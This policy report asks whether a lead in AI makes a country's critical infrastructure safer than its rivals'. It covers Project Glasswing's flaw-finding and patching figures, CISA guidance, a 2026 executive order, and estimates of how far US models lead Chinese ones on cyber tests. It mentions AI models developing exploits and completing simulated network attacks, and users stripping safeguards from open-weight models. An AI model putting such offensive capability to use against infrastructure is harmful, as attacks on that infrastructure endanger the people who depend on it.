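# Does Leading in AI Make a Country's Critical Infrastructure Safer Than Its Rivals'?

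## The claim that leading in AI makes a country's infrastructure safer

Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure would endanger many people or a state's ability to function, such as power grids, water systems, telecoms, hospitals, finance and military command. The United States divides its own into 16 sectors. Operators in some of them used artificial intelligence (AI) long before chatbots. *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI* (Crichton, Ji and colleagues, 2024) traces the automatic scanning of security logs back to the 1990s. Since then, AI has become more capable and states have competed harder over it. In this report, the leader is the state whose developers have the most capable AI, and the rival is a competing state that is behind it. The lead time is the number of months between the leader gaining a capability and the rival gaining it.

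The strongest argument for leading is that old infrastructure is full of flaws nobody has found, and the country with the best AI can look for its own before anyone else can. It can search the software of its grid, hospitals and command networks, repair what it finds, and put better fault detection on equipment it cannot replace. By the time a rival has AI good enough to attack through those flaws, they are gone. The rival's systems still have theirs, because the rival has not had the tools for long enough. And because the leader keeps improving its AI, the rival only reaches a level the leader has already passed.

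### Three versions of the claim

That argument combines three claims that need different evidence. The leader has an absolute advantage if its own critical systems fail less often or less badly than they would have without its AI. It has a relative advantage if its lead in AI makes those systems fail less than the rival's. The advantage is durable if the gap persists, either because the rival never catches up or because the early start leaves something the rival cannot quickly copy, such as years of equipment repairs.

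An example with invented figures shows how an absolute gain in safety differs from a relative advantage, and how a relative advantage can be temporary. Let L be a country's expected yearly loss from accidents and attacks on its critical systems, calculated by multiplying the probability of each kind of failure by the damage it would do and adding the results. Suppose the leader and its rival both start at L = 10. The leader's utilities install some of the new defensive tools, and its loss falls to 8. The rival has only older models, but its few large utilities install them everywhere, and its loss falls to 7. The leader is safer than it was, but less safe than the rival. Now suppose the rival does nothing at first and stays at 10. The leader then has a relative advantage of 2, which disappears eighteen months later when the rival's utilities buy equivalent tools and its loss also falls to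 8.

A country can also have the relative advantage without the absolute one. If the leader's operators build in AI too early and their loss rises to 12, while the loss of a rival that copies them with worse models rises to 15, the leader is safer than its rival but less safe than it was before. A defence ministry might count that as a success, but patients in a hospital whose systems had failed would not.

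A country therefore has a "safety advantage" only if its lead in AI makes its expected loss lower than its rival's. A rich country with a new grid may lose less than a poor one with an old grid for reasons that have nothing to do with AI.

### Infrastructure, safety and security

The hardest part of critical infrastructure to improve is its operational technology (OT), the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps, valves and breakers. Owners often keep these computers in service for decades, and they cannot easily stop a water plant to update them.

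Safety is freedom from harm by accident, malfunction or unintended behaviour, and security is protection against harm that someone intends. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), the main official guidance on AI in these systems, defines the terms slightly differently. It always uses "safety" to mean physical safety, the prevention of injury and damage by machinery, and "security" to mean the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. This difference in wording seldom matters, but safety and security need to be kept separate because one change can improve safety and weaken security. For example, a model that monitors a pump for signs of wear may prevent an accident, but if it runs in a vendor's cloud and needs a permanent connection into the plant, it also gives an attacker a new way in. The sum L counts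 both effects, and a country that reports only the prevented accidents will overstate its gain.

### Four ways of building AI in

Engineers commonly use the Purdue Model to sort an industrial site's computers into six levels, numbered 0 to 5. Sensors and actuators are at level 0, and their controllers are at level 1. The screens and software people use to supervise a process or a whole site are at levels 2 and 3, and business networks are at levels 4 and 5. CISA and its partner agencies place most predictive machine learning, which forecasts or classifies from measurements, at levels 0 to 3. They place large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots and software agents, mainly at levels 4 and 5, where the models may work on data exported from the plant.

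The leading AI developers compete mostly on LLMs and agents, while the AI closest to the pumps and breakers consists largely of small, specialised models. A country can therefore be far ahead in LLMs and agents without being ahead in these specialised models.

The most limited use of AI is to advise operators. Software analyzes measurements and gives an operator a forecast or recommendation, and the operator decides what to do. Equipment makers now build models into their devices to predict changes in a power grid's frequency. Frequency falls when consumption exceeds generation, so an operator with some warning can bring on reserves before protective equipment starts to disconnect customers.

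AI also detects faults and intrusions. Some operators use models to find early signs of equipment trouble in data from their supervisory control systems, and security teams use them to look for intrusions in network traffic and log files. CISA and its partners illustrate how an operator might judge such a tool with a fictional model that should predict an industrial generator's failure 30 days ahead and reduce its downtime by 25 per cent. They also ask operators to compare false alarms with the base rate of real faults, because false alarms can outnumber correct ones when faults are rare. If a machine is failing on one day in a thousand, a detector that is right 99 per cent of the time, whether or not the machine is failing, will raise about ten false alarms for each correct one.

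A third use of AI is controlling equipment. The device is usually a programmable logic controller, a small industrial computer that follows fixed rules to open a valve or trip a breaker. Some modern controllers also run lightweight, pre-trained models, for instance to balance loads or keep a process in a known safe state. More ambitious control has developed more slowly. In a 2024 survey, Crichton and colleagues found no explicit example of generative AI, the family that includes LLMs, in operational technology, and only limited use of older methods. They attributed this partly to operators' fear of causing errors in critical equipment. Real-time control of energy systems under human supervision was still only a prospect at the time.

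The strongest form of the claim relies most on using AI to repair software. A model reads program code, finds a vulnerability (a flaw that an attacker can use) and proposes a patch, the change that removes it. Crichton and colleagues listed mitigating code vulnerabilities among the potential uses that generative AI had opened up. Most of this work happens away from the plant, at a software company or in a utility's IT department. A patch protects only the machines it is installed on, so a country can lead the world in writing patches and still run a water system with many old flaws.

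It is hard to tell how widely operators have adopted any of this. CISA and its partners describe uses by type of device, not by operator. Crichton and colleagues could not establish how many of the thousands of organisations in finance, energy and water use AI, or for what, and they often could not tell whether a reported use was running, planned or merely feasible. They did find large differences in money and expertise between operators, both within and across sectors. A national advantage is hard to assert because it depends on installed systems, and nobody has a good count of them.

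### The official guidance

CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, published the guidance on 3 December 2025 with the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the cyber security agencies of Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Compliance is voluntary. The guidance has four principles: understand AI, consider whether each use makes sense, establish governance and testing, and build in oversight and ways to fail safely.

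The agencies advise owners to ask, before buying an AI system, whether an established technology already meets the need. Owners should first test the system on equipment that is not in service, and set thresholds at which a process reverts to conventional automation or manual control. They should also prefer designs in which the plant pushes data out to the AI, so that the AI never has a standing connection into the plant. The agencies single out systems that act directly on equipment, where a problem can escalate before operators notice it, and want a person in the loop. They say LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, because a model can fabricate a plausible answer and engineers have trouble auditing how it reached one.

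This advice is consistent with the claim that leading helps, but it limits how fast a careful operator can use a better model to make a plant safer. A country that follows the advice will use part of its lead time for testing. The agencies also note that current international technical standards for AI mostly fit ordinary IT, and that AI systems may not meet the safety certifications that critical equipment requires.

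### Who holds what

The US government comes closest to making the full claim. In *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025), the Trump administration describes a race for global dominance and expects the country with the largest AI ecosystem to gain "broad economic and military benefits". It therefore wants the United States to out-innovate its competitors in the "development and distribution" of AI in every field. It treats distribution as no less important than invention, and identifies slow adoption by large organisations, including in healthcare, as today's bottleneck. Its proposed remedy is a "try-first" culture across industry, which is in tension with the advice CISA and its partners gave five months later to check first whether an older technology would do.

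The White House makes a more modest claim about infrastructure itself. It argues that many owners of critical systems have little money, that AI is an excellent defensive tool, and that owners who keep adopting it can "stay ahead of emerging threats". This is the absolute version of the claim, because it compares owners with attackers rather than with the state of China's grid. The administration adds that the AI owners install also becomes a target, for example through data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from. It proposes a centre through which operators would share information on such threats.

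Other parts of the plan make it harder to argue that leading in AI makes a country's infrastructure safer than its rivals'. The administration wants to stop adversaries from "free-riding" on American innovation, yet it encourages open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters so that anyone in the world can run and alter them. It also acknowledges that American energy capacity has stagnated since the 1970s while China rapidly built out its grid, so the United States may be installing AI on older equipment than China is.

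In March 2025, Jim Mitre, a vice president of the research organisation RAND, told a Senate subcommittee on cybersecurity that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at or above human level across a wide variety of cognitive tasks, might bring a significant first-mover advantage (Mitre, 2025, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*). He asked the senators to imagine a laboratory whose next model could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 per cent of human ones. His example of the advantage was a "splendid first cyber strike" that exploits the weaknesses in an enemy's defences so thoroughly that the enemy cannot retaliate with a cyberattack. He presented this as a danger to plan for, because it could upset military balances and speed up the AI race. Such an advantage would make the rival's systems less secure without fixing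 any flaws in the leader's own. Mitre also said that, in the history of military innovation, the ability to adopt a technology has mattered more than reaching it first.

In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon doubts that the most extreme version of such a strike is possible. He argues that AGI will not let a state disarm a well-prepared nuclear power, because nobody can rehearse so complex an attack under real conditions and the defender can use decoys, isolated networks and other ways to deliver its weapons.

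Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy who had written in 2018 about the accidents that a race for military technology can cause, thinks that leading in AI gives a country a temporary advantage. In a July 2025 interview, ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, he argued that AI automates both the defence of software and attacks on it, and that whichever proves stronger in the long run, the first mover's advantage is "significant but perishable". A state that gets there first can defend its own systems before others attack them. It can also plant exploits (code that uses a flaw) in an opponent's software and deter the opponent by what those could do. Only the defensive use makes the leader's own infrastructure sounder, since deterrence relies on threat and may not work. Because the advantage is perishable, Danzig argued, the Pentagon should adopt present-day AI within months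 or a few years rather than wait for AGI, which he expects to arrive unevenly and not to settle the contest between attackers and defenders. Google's *AI and the future of national security* likewise urges speed, arguing that America is ahead but its advantage "may not last".

David Frelinger and Karl Mueller of RAND argue in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) that an all-out race towards AGI, in which each side expects the winner to gain an overwhelming and enduring lead, poses serious risks to the United States itself. Their alternative is inspired by the developments that steadied the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. The United States would make its AI ecosystem more resilient and build up the means to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, so that it could ride out the transition whoever was ahead. They don't intend the strategy to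 win the race or to slow it. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, adds a competitive argument for resilience, holding that even modest advantages in it could compound into decisive ones.

Mueller had made a related point in his chapter of the 2025 collection. Leaders act on what they believe about AGI, so a state that thinks its rival is about to gain a decisive advantage may attack first, even if the advantage is imaginary. The other contributors disagree about the remedy, particularly about speed. Miles Brundage argues that racing already leads companies to cut corners on safety and security, while Sarah Kreps thinks a faster and more transparent race could be more stable because it would shorten the period in which neither side knows what the other has.

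## Finding and repairing flaws before rivals can use them

Danzig described the best case for a safety advantage, in which the leading state uses its early months in the lead to defend its own systems. American companies have been trying this since April 2026, when one developer gave selected defenders early access to a model that finds software flaws faster than people can. Its models have since found tens of thousands of possible flaws in open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse. The people who maintain this software have repaired only a small fraction of them.

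### From discovery to installation

Anthropic's (2026) public disclosure dashboard lists a high-severity flaw in open62541, a software library that industrial machines use to exchange data. The library multiplies the dimensions of an incoming table of values to check its size. If the result is too big to store, it wraps round to a smaller number, and the program may then write data to the wrong place in memory. Attackers look for such errors because they can sometimes use them to crash a machine or take control of it.

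Suppose that a controller in a water plant contains this library. A model first reads the code and flags a possible flaw, which Anthropic calls a candidate because it may be a false alarm. One of six outside security firms then tries to reproduce the flaw and judges how serious it is. If the flaw is real, the firm reports it privately to the maintainers so that they can work on a repair before attackers hear of it. By long-standing software industry convention, the finder publishes the details 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if the patch comes sooner.

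The maintainers write the patch and test it to check that it removes the flaw and breaks nothing else. They take two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw found by Anthropic's search. Once they publish the patch, attackers can compare the old code with the new, work out what was wrong, and attack machines that still run the old version, so everyone who uses the software needs to install the patch quickly.

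A browser fix goes through these last steps quickly because the company that maintains the browser also builds and tests it, then sends the update over the internet to users, who need only restart the program. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox while testing Anthropic's model.

The patch to open62541 has to go through more steps to reach the water plant. The controller's manufacturer must first notice that its product contains the library, then build the patched version into new firmware (the software inside the device) and test it on every model it still supports. The utility then has to find out that it owns an affected controller, try the new firmware on spare equipment, and wait for a day when it can stop the process. If the manufacturer no longer supports a twenty-year-old controller, there may never be an update, and the utility can only make the flaw harder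 to reach, for instance by disconnecting the controller from other networks.

AI has sped up finding flaws and writing patches more than it has sped up installing them. In August 2025 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, in which teams' systems had to find and patch flaws without human help. DARPA had planted flaws in real open-source programs. It reported that the finalists' systems found 54 of them and patched 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. The systems also found 18 real flaws that DARPA had not planted. DARPA could score patches for its own flaws immediately because it knew where those flaws were. Maintainers don't have that advantage, and the contest did not require operators to install the patches.

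The U.S. National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) identifies patch deployment as one of the defensive tasks that are hard to speed up. Several teams have to coordinate across several systems, and a careless change can cause the failure it was supposed to prevent.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched the main test of early access on 7 April 2026 with Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft and several other large organisations. In the announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said it did not plan to release its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public, because the model could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting flaws. The partners and more than 40 other organisations would use the model to look for flaws in their own software and in the open-source software they depend on.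 Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free usage and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

Its first examples support the premise that old software is full of undiscovered flaws. The model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security that runs firewalls and other critical infrastructure. The flaw let anyone who could connect to a machine running OpenBSD crash it. The model also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting it. Maintainers have patched both flaws.

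In a 22 May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said that it and its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, had found 2,000 flaws in its most important systems and rated 400 of them high or critical. Several partners said they were finding flaws more than ten times faster than before.

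This total comes from a company that sells access to the model. Outsiders cannot check it because most of the details are still secret. Publishing them before users install the patches would help attackers. Some independent evidence supports the general picture. According to Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multistep attacks from start to finish. Epoch AI, a research organisation, studied publicly disclosed flaws reported by 21 notable organisations, including Microsoft, Google and Linux. It judged that easier discovery almost certainly accounts for part of the recent increase in disclosures.

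Anthropic also did not say how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners had repaired. It did say that the latest release from Palo Alto Networks, a security company, contained more than five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. Companies that own their code can fix it quickly. In three weeks, customers of a separate Anthropic product used a weaker, publicly available model to patch more than 2,100 flaws, mostly in their own software.

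### Reported and repaired

Anthropic reports that by May it had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, and its model had rated 6,202 of its findings as high or critical severity. People, mostly at outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of these. They confirmed that 1,587 were real but agreed with the model's severity rating for only 1,094, so the model had overrated or misjudged more than a third of the findings they checked. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75.

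The counts for flaws of every severity are larger. A message on the Openwall (2026) security mailing list records the dashboard's figures for 22 May, which Anthropic has since updated.

| Open-source flaws, all severities | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates the models produced | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
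| Patched by maintainers | 97 | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about one reported flaw in sixteen by May and about one in eight by November. Even the later share overstates how many flaws were fixed in practice, because Anthropic counts a flaw as patched once the maintainers release a fix, whether or not anyone has installed it. The May figure was low partly because most reports were only weeks old, but by November many maintainers had had their reports for months.

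Most of the delay comes from the steps that people carry out. By November, outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 candidates and confirmed 6,009 as real, but only 1,862 of those had been reported to maintainers. Some of the rest were duplicates or faults that maintainers were unlikely to fix, while others were waiting because neither Anthropic nor the firms had the capacity to report them. Anthropic sent another 3,225 findings straight to maintainers without outside review.

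Many maintainers of open-source software are volunteers. The lead developer of curl, a common tool for transferring data, said that security reports had doubled in a year, according to the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they need time to design patches. Their workload matters beyond the software industry because hospitals, banks, telecoms and transport companies all run on open-source code, as the Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* points out.

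In October Anthropic tried to get around the shortage of reviewers with a scanner that lets maintainers request a search and sort the findings themselves. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reported that the company had already sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked for all findings in bulk. Skipping outside review avoids the wait for reviewers but leaves maintainers with more reports to check. By early November, curl's maintainer had rejected 19 of 34 reports as describing no vulnerability and confirmed six, all of low severity. Curl is only one project, but these results are far worse than those of the outside firms, which had confirmed as real 94.2 per cent of the findings they reviewed.

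The sharpest public criticism comes from the security vendor VulnCheck, in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Its researcher Patrick Garrity counted 217 repaired flaws in Anthropic's ledger, the detailed register behind the dashboard, with only 15 new repairs between early September and early November. The dashboard shows 629 repairs. The two figures are hard to reconcile, and the true number is uncertain. By either count, maintainers have repaired less than 2 per cent of the candidates.

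Garrity also found that attackers had used only 2 of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws he could attribute to Anthropic. He takes this as a sign that the flaws were less dangerous than the company implied. The number could also be low because maintainers repaired the flaws before attackers found them, so we can't tell from it whether the project prevented any harm.

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that matches another of the company's own. He is therefore also wrong to read the rise in the ledger's duplicates, from 2 to about 1,670 in two months, as outsiders finding the same flaws while Anthropic's reports sat waiting. VulnCheck provides better evidence that outsiders found flaws first. In September it identified 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, and in June it described a flaw in OpenSSL, the encryption library,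 that a company named AISLE had found and fixed well before Anthropic's report.

### Who gains from a patch

A patch to open-source software protects anyone who installs it, including the rival. If the maintainers of open62541 publish a fix, a Chinese water company can download it on the same day as an American one. The same is true of operating systems and browsers that companies sell around the world. Most of the repairs Anthropic has documented are of this kind. They reduce L, the expected yearly loss in the earlier example, for both countries, and the leader gains an advantage only if its operators install the patches sooner.

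The leader can gain more from repairing code that only its own organisations run. A bank's payment system or a utility's billing software may contain flaws that no outsider can repair, and a partner in Glasswing can search such code before attackers have an equally good model. Anthropic draws on the project to argue that the new capabilities are another reason why the United States and its allies must keep a "decisive lead" in AI. But the public figures provide almost no information about private code in critical infrastructure, where an advantage over rivals would have to appear.

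The leader could also keep a flaw secret and leave its rival exposed, but then its own operators would have to repair it without the rival noticing. This is nearly impossible for a widely used open-source library, because the maintainers publish every change to the code.

### Attack and defence over time

The National Academies' experts expect advances in AI to favour attackers in the near term, though they present this as a judgement and make no formal findings. AI can easily reduce an attacker's work, such as finding a flaw, writing code to exploit it and deceiving an employee, to fewer, faster steps. Defenders have to check alerts, coordinate several teams and change systems that must keep running. They also have to protect everything, while an attacker needs only one way in. Glasswing's figures fit this view, since its models speed up discovery for whoever has them, but defenders have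 to do all the slow steps.

The long run may favor defenders because a given version of a program contains a finite number of flaws, and each patch removes one for good as long as it doesn't introduce another. Developers can also rewrite old code in a memory-safe language, which prevents a program from reading or writing outside its own memory. Most of the flaws whose details Anthropic has published are errors of this kind, including the one in open62541, so rewriting could remove whole classes of flaws at once. The share may be lower in software Anthropic has not searched. AI could make rewriting much cheaper and help developers check new code before releasing it.

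Having a finite number of flaws to repair helps a defender less than it seems to while many remain. Suppose a utility's software has 100 flaws, any one of which would let an attacker in, and the attacker finds ten of them at random. If the utility has repaired 60, the chance that at least one of those ten is still unrepaired is more than 99 in 100. With 90 repaired, the attacker still succeeds about two times in three. The risk falls to one in ten only when the utility has repaired 99.

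Real attackers do not search at random. If their models find the same flaws as the defender's models, repairing those few flaws removes most of the danger early on. The OpenSSL case suggests that different searchers do sometimes find the same flaw. Such overlap makes repair more valuable and delay more dangerous, because an attacker with a similar model is likely to find a flaw that has been in Anthropic's queue for months. The danger therefore depends heavily on how soon rivals have such models, and Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have them within 6 to 12 months.

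Developers also introduce new flaws as they add code, and they may do so faster if AI helps them write it faster. The total number of flaws falls only while operators remove old ones faster than developers ship new ones.

The National Academies' experts therefore see hope for defenders even if some flaws go unfound. They describe a future in which AI continuously checks an organisation's systems, repairs them, looks for intruders and responds to attacks, all using one current picture of the network. This could give defenders a lasting structural advantage, because they can see inside their own systems and attackers mostly cannot. It would take sustained investment, and the experts warn that AI agents inside the defence would themselves become targets.

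For the interim, Anthropic recommends more modest measures: strict default settings, logins that require more than a password, and comprehensive logs. These help even when a patch arrives late, and a water utility can adopt them without access to a frontier model.

### The June 2026 order

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order intended to make early access national policy. Mythos Preview and similar models prompted the order, according to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026).

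Trump ordered officials to design a voluntary framework for models with advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests. A developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing such a model to other "trusted partners", and can help officials choose partners who will use it to protect critical infrastructure. This section of the order explicitly does not authorize compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

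David Sacks, a former White House adviser, said that an earlier draft had provided for a 90-day review. He called the shorter period a "game changer" because developers could comply without delaying their releases, and said that every day counts in the AI race. The change shows that competition for the lead can reduce the time available for defence. Thirty days is enough to write a typical patch for a serious flaw, but only a third of the disclosure window that the software industry has long allowed for repairs.

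The order also required an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse that would keep government and industry from searching the same software twice, confirm the flaws they find, and decide which to repair first. The administration announced it on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle. According to *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026), a White House official told reporters that engineers from industry and government were working together on the repairs. This collaboration would address the shortage of people that has slowed Glasswing, although officials declined to name the companies taking part.

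Gold Eagle mainly coordinates and does not order companies to fix anything. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) noted at the launch that the administration had not said which agency would run it from day to day or how it would protect its data. A list of unrepaired flaws in American infrastructure would be valuable to a rival that stole it. A month later, experts interviewed for Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) called the government's promises overblown but thought the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first.

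At a hearing the day after the signing, Senator Mark Warner objected to the whole voluntary design, telling Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that it would put the banking system and national security at risk, according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Bessent backs Trump’s AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026). Bessent replied that the order balanced innovation and safety well, and that the largest banks were already working with the AI companies. Those banks are among the infrastructure owners who need the least help.

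### Organisations outside the schemes

The first Glasswing partners were mainly technology companies. Anthropic acknowledged in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that power, water, healthcare and communications had not been well represented. It added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, many of them in those industries, and estimated that for most of the new partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing partners with such wide reach makes sense when access is scarce, since one repair at a large supplier can protect thousands of its customers. But a small town's water company must then wait for its suppliers to act.

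Anthropic had admitted roughly 200 organisations by June, but it expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will eventually need the most advanced tools. In the first weeks, partners could not freely share what they found. By late May Anthropic had allowed them to share findings more widely, including with regulators and open-source maintainers, according to Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws*. On 6 October it opened a larger programme with three tiers of access, for which security professionals can apply, but a utility with no security staff has nobody to make the application.

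Trump's order directed officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain security tools and, where appropriate, the most capable models. But the binding instructions in that part of the order cover the federal government's civilian systems, while private and local operators are only offered help. Under the one provision on grants, officials are to check whether existing programmes have money for applicants developing AI to detect vulnerabilities. Trump set aside no new money for the engineers who would have to test and install the patches.

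## How long a head start lasts

A utility that needs a year to install new firmware gains little from a four-month lead in AI. Most recent estimates put American AI developers between four and eight months ahead of Chinese ones, depending on what the evaluators test.

### Estimates of the lead

Outside evaluators cannot test the models that Chinese companies keep private, so they test the open-weight models those companies publish. They give a Chinese model a set of tasks, look for the American closed model that did about as well, and count the months between the two release dates.

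Epoch AI measures general ability with its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In May 2026 it found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. That lag equals 8 points on the index, roughly the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the October 2025 estimate was about three months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) estimated a longer lag in May, putting DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, about eight months behind the frontier.

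The choice of benchmarks may explain part of the difference. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. Developers can train towards public benchmarks because they can see them in advance.

The most detailed evidence on cyberattacks is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2026. AISI tested DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai, on 70 short tasks. The easiest needed some technical background and the hardest more than ten years' experience in security. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February. AISI also measured how many steps of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network the models could complete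 on their own. The whole attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. On this test, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI therefore estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it ran only a few such simulations, and none included defenders who fight back. It also cautioned that the estimate is not a prediction of how soon an open-weight model will match Mythos Preview, the model behind Project Glasswing. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had observed.

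Results since July vary widely. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes a joint AISI and CAISI test of Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model from Moonshot AI. The test measured how far models got in turning each of 41 real flaws in the Chrome browser's V8 engine into a working attack. Leading American models averaged about 76 per cent, while CAISI gave Kimi K3 a score of 32.

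Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, came much closer. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks of security work because it considered the model so capable at exploiting flaws. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* describes several later assessments. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 developed working attacks in 12 per cent of attempts, against 14 per cent for Mythos. CAISI's parent agency estimated that GLM-5.3 lagged the leading American systems by about four months. But when the security firm Irregular tested it on 13 multi-stage attacks, it completed only three, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical assessment. Epoch AI estimated in October that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind on cyber tasks.

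In November, Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reported a test in which a Chinese model did not lag behind American ones. The Israeli firm A Security planted flaws in web applications and had seven models look for them. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93 per cent of the flaws in every run, more than any of the five closed models from Google, xAI and OpenAI. The firm did not test Anthropic's models, and the applications were much simpler than a power company's network.

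The gap seems smallest for finding and exploiting a single flaw, and larger for long attacks that combine many steps. This is a disadvantage for a leader that hopes to repair its infrastructure first, because it has to find single flaws before its rival does.

It also complicates forecasts of when a Chinese model will equal Mythos. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* cites a co-founder of Z.ai, who promised one before the end of 2026, and the American think tank IAPS, which expected one in February 2027. GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos on Anthropic's exploit test within six months of Glasswing's launch, but Irregular's tests of longer attacks suggest that it was still some way behind.

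All these estimates compare release dates. Anthropic had Mythos Preview before announcing it, and a Chinese company may have a better model than any it has released, so the real lead could be longer or shorter than the published figures.

### How a rival catches up

The rival can develop the capability itself. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that this is harder for China than many Americans fear. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it lacks the advanced chips and memory to turn that power into computing. America has also kept most of its leading Chinese-origin AI researchers. Of 100 who were at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Qian concludes that the American lead has lasted, and that people in Washington keep demanding a bigger one but cannot say how big would be enough.

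A shortage of chips also limits how many copies of a model a country can run, so a rival with an equally good model might still search its own code more slowly. It would probably start with its most important systems. In the ChinaTalk discussion, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment expects Beijing to respond to a Mythos-level model with its own version of Glasswing, first for government systems and critical infrastructure, then for selected companies, and only later with a wide release. China already has a regulator that tests models before release, so it could organise this faster than Washington did.

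A cheaper way to catch up is distillation, in which a developer sends a better model a large number of questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The developer avoids much of the trial and error by which the better model learned to answer well. But distillation works only on abilities the leader makes available. American companies restrict access to their strongest cyber models, so a developer that relies on distillation may catch up in ordinary programming sooner than in exploiting software flaws. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's poor performance on exploits. Restricting access therefore protects the lead, but it also keeps the model from defenders who could have used it.

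Open weights let people use a model without training one. If an American company publishes a model's weights, America's lead over China in that model ends the same day. When a Chinese company publishes, the main beneficiaries are people who could never have trained such a model, including criminals. Users can remove the safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies. AISI also found that these models are cheap to run. One long attempt at the simulated network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An American water company therefore has to finish its repairs before the next strong open-weight release, regardless of what the Chinese state can do.

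A rival could catch up even faster by stealing a model. The model's weights are files, and an intruder or disloyal employee who copied them would get the result of the whole training effort, much as criminals have used leaked cyber tools that intelligence agencies built. If the theft went undetected, the leading country would keep planning around a lead it no longer had.

### Beijing's draft export controls

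Until recently Chinese companies spread their models as widely as they could. On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed restricting this by adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to a catalogue of those that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists the exports the ministries want to ban outright, including AI that generates and disguises malicious code and could attack critical infrastructure. Exporting some AI for discovering vulnerabilities would require a licence.

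A licence would also be needed for the weights of the largest models. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains the three thresholds, any one of which would trigger the requirement: 10^26 computing operations in training, two trillion parameters, or a place in the global top ten on almost any recognised ranking. No released Chinese model had reached the computing threshold by 20 October, and the largest training runs had used about a fifth of that amount. Four models had passed the parameter threshold.

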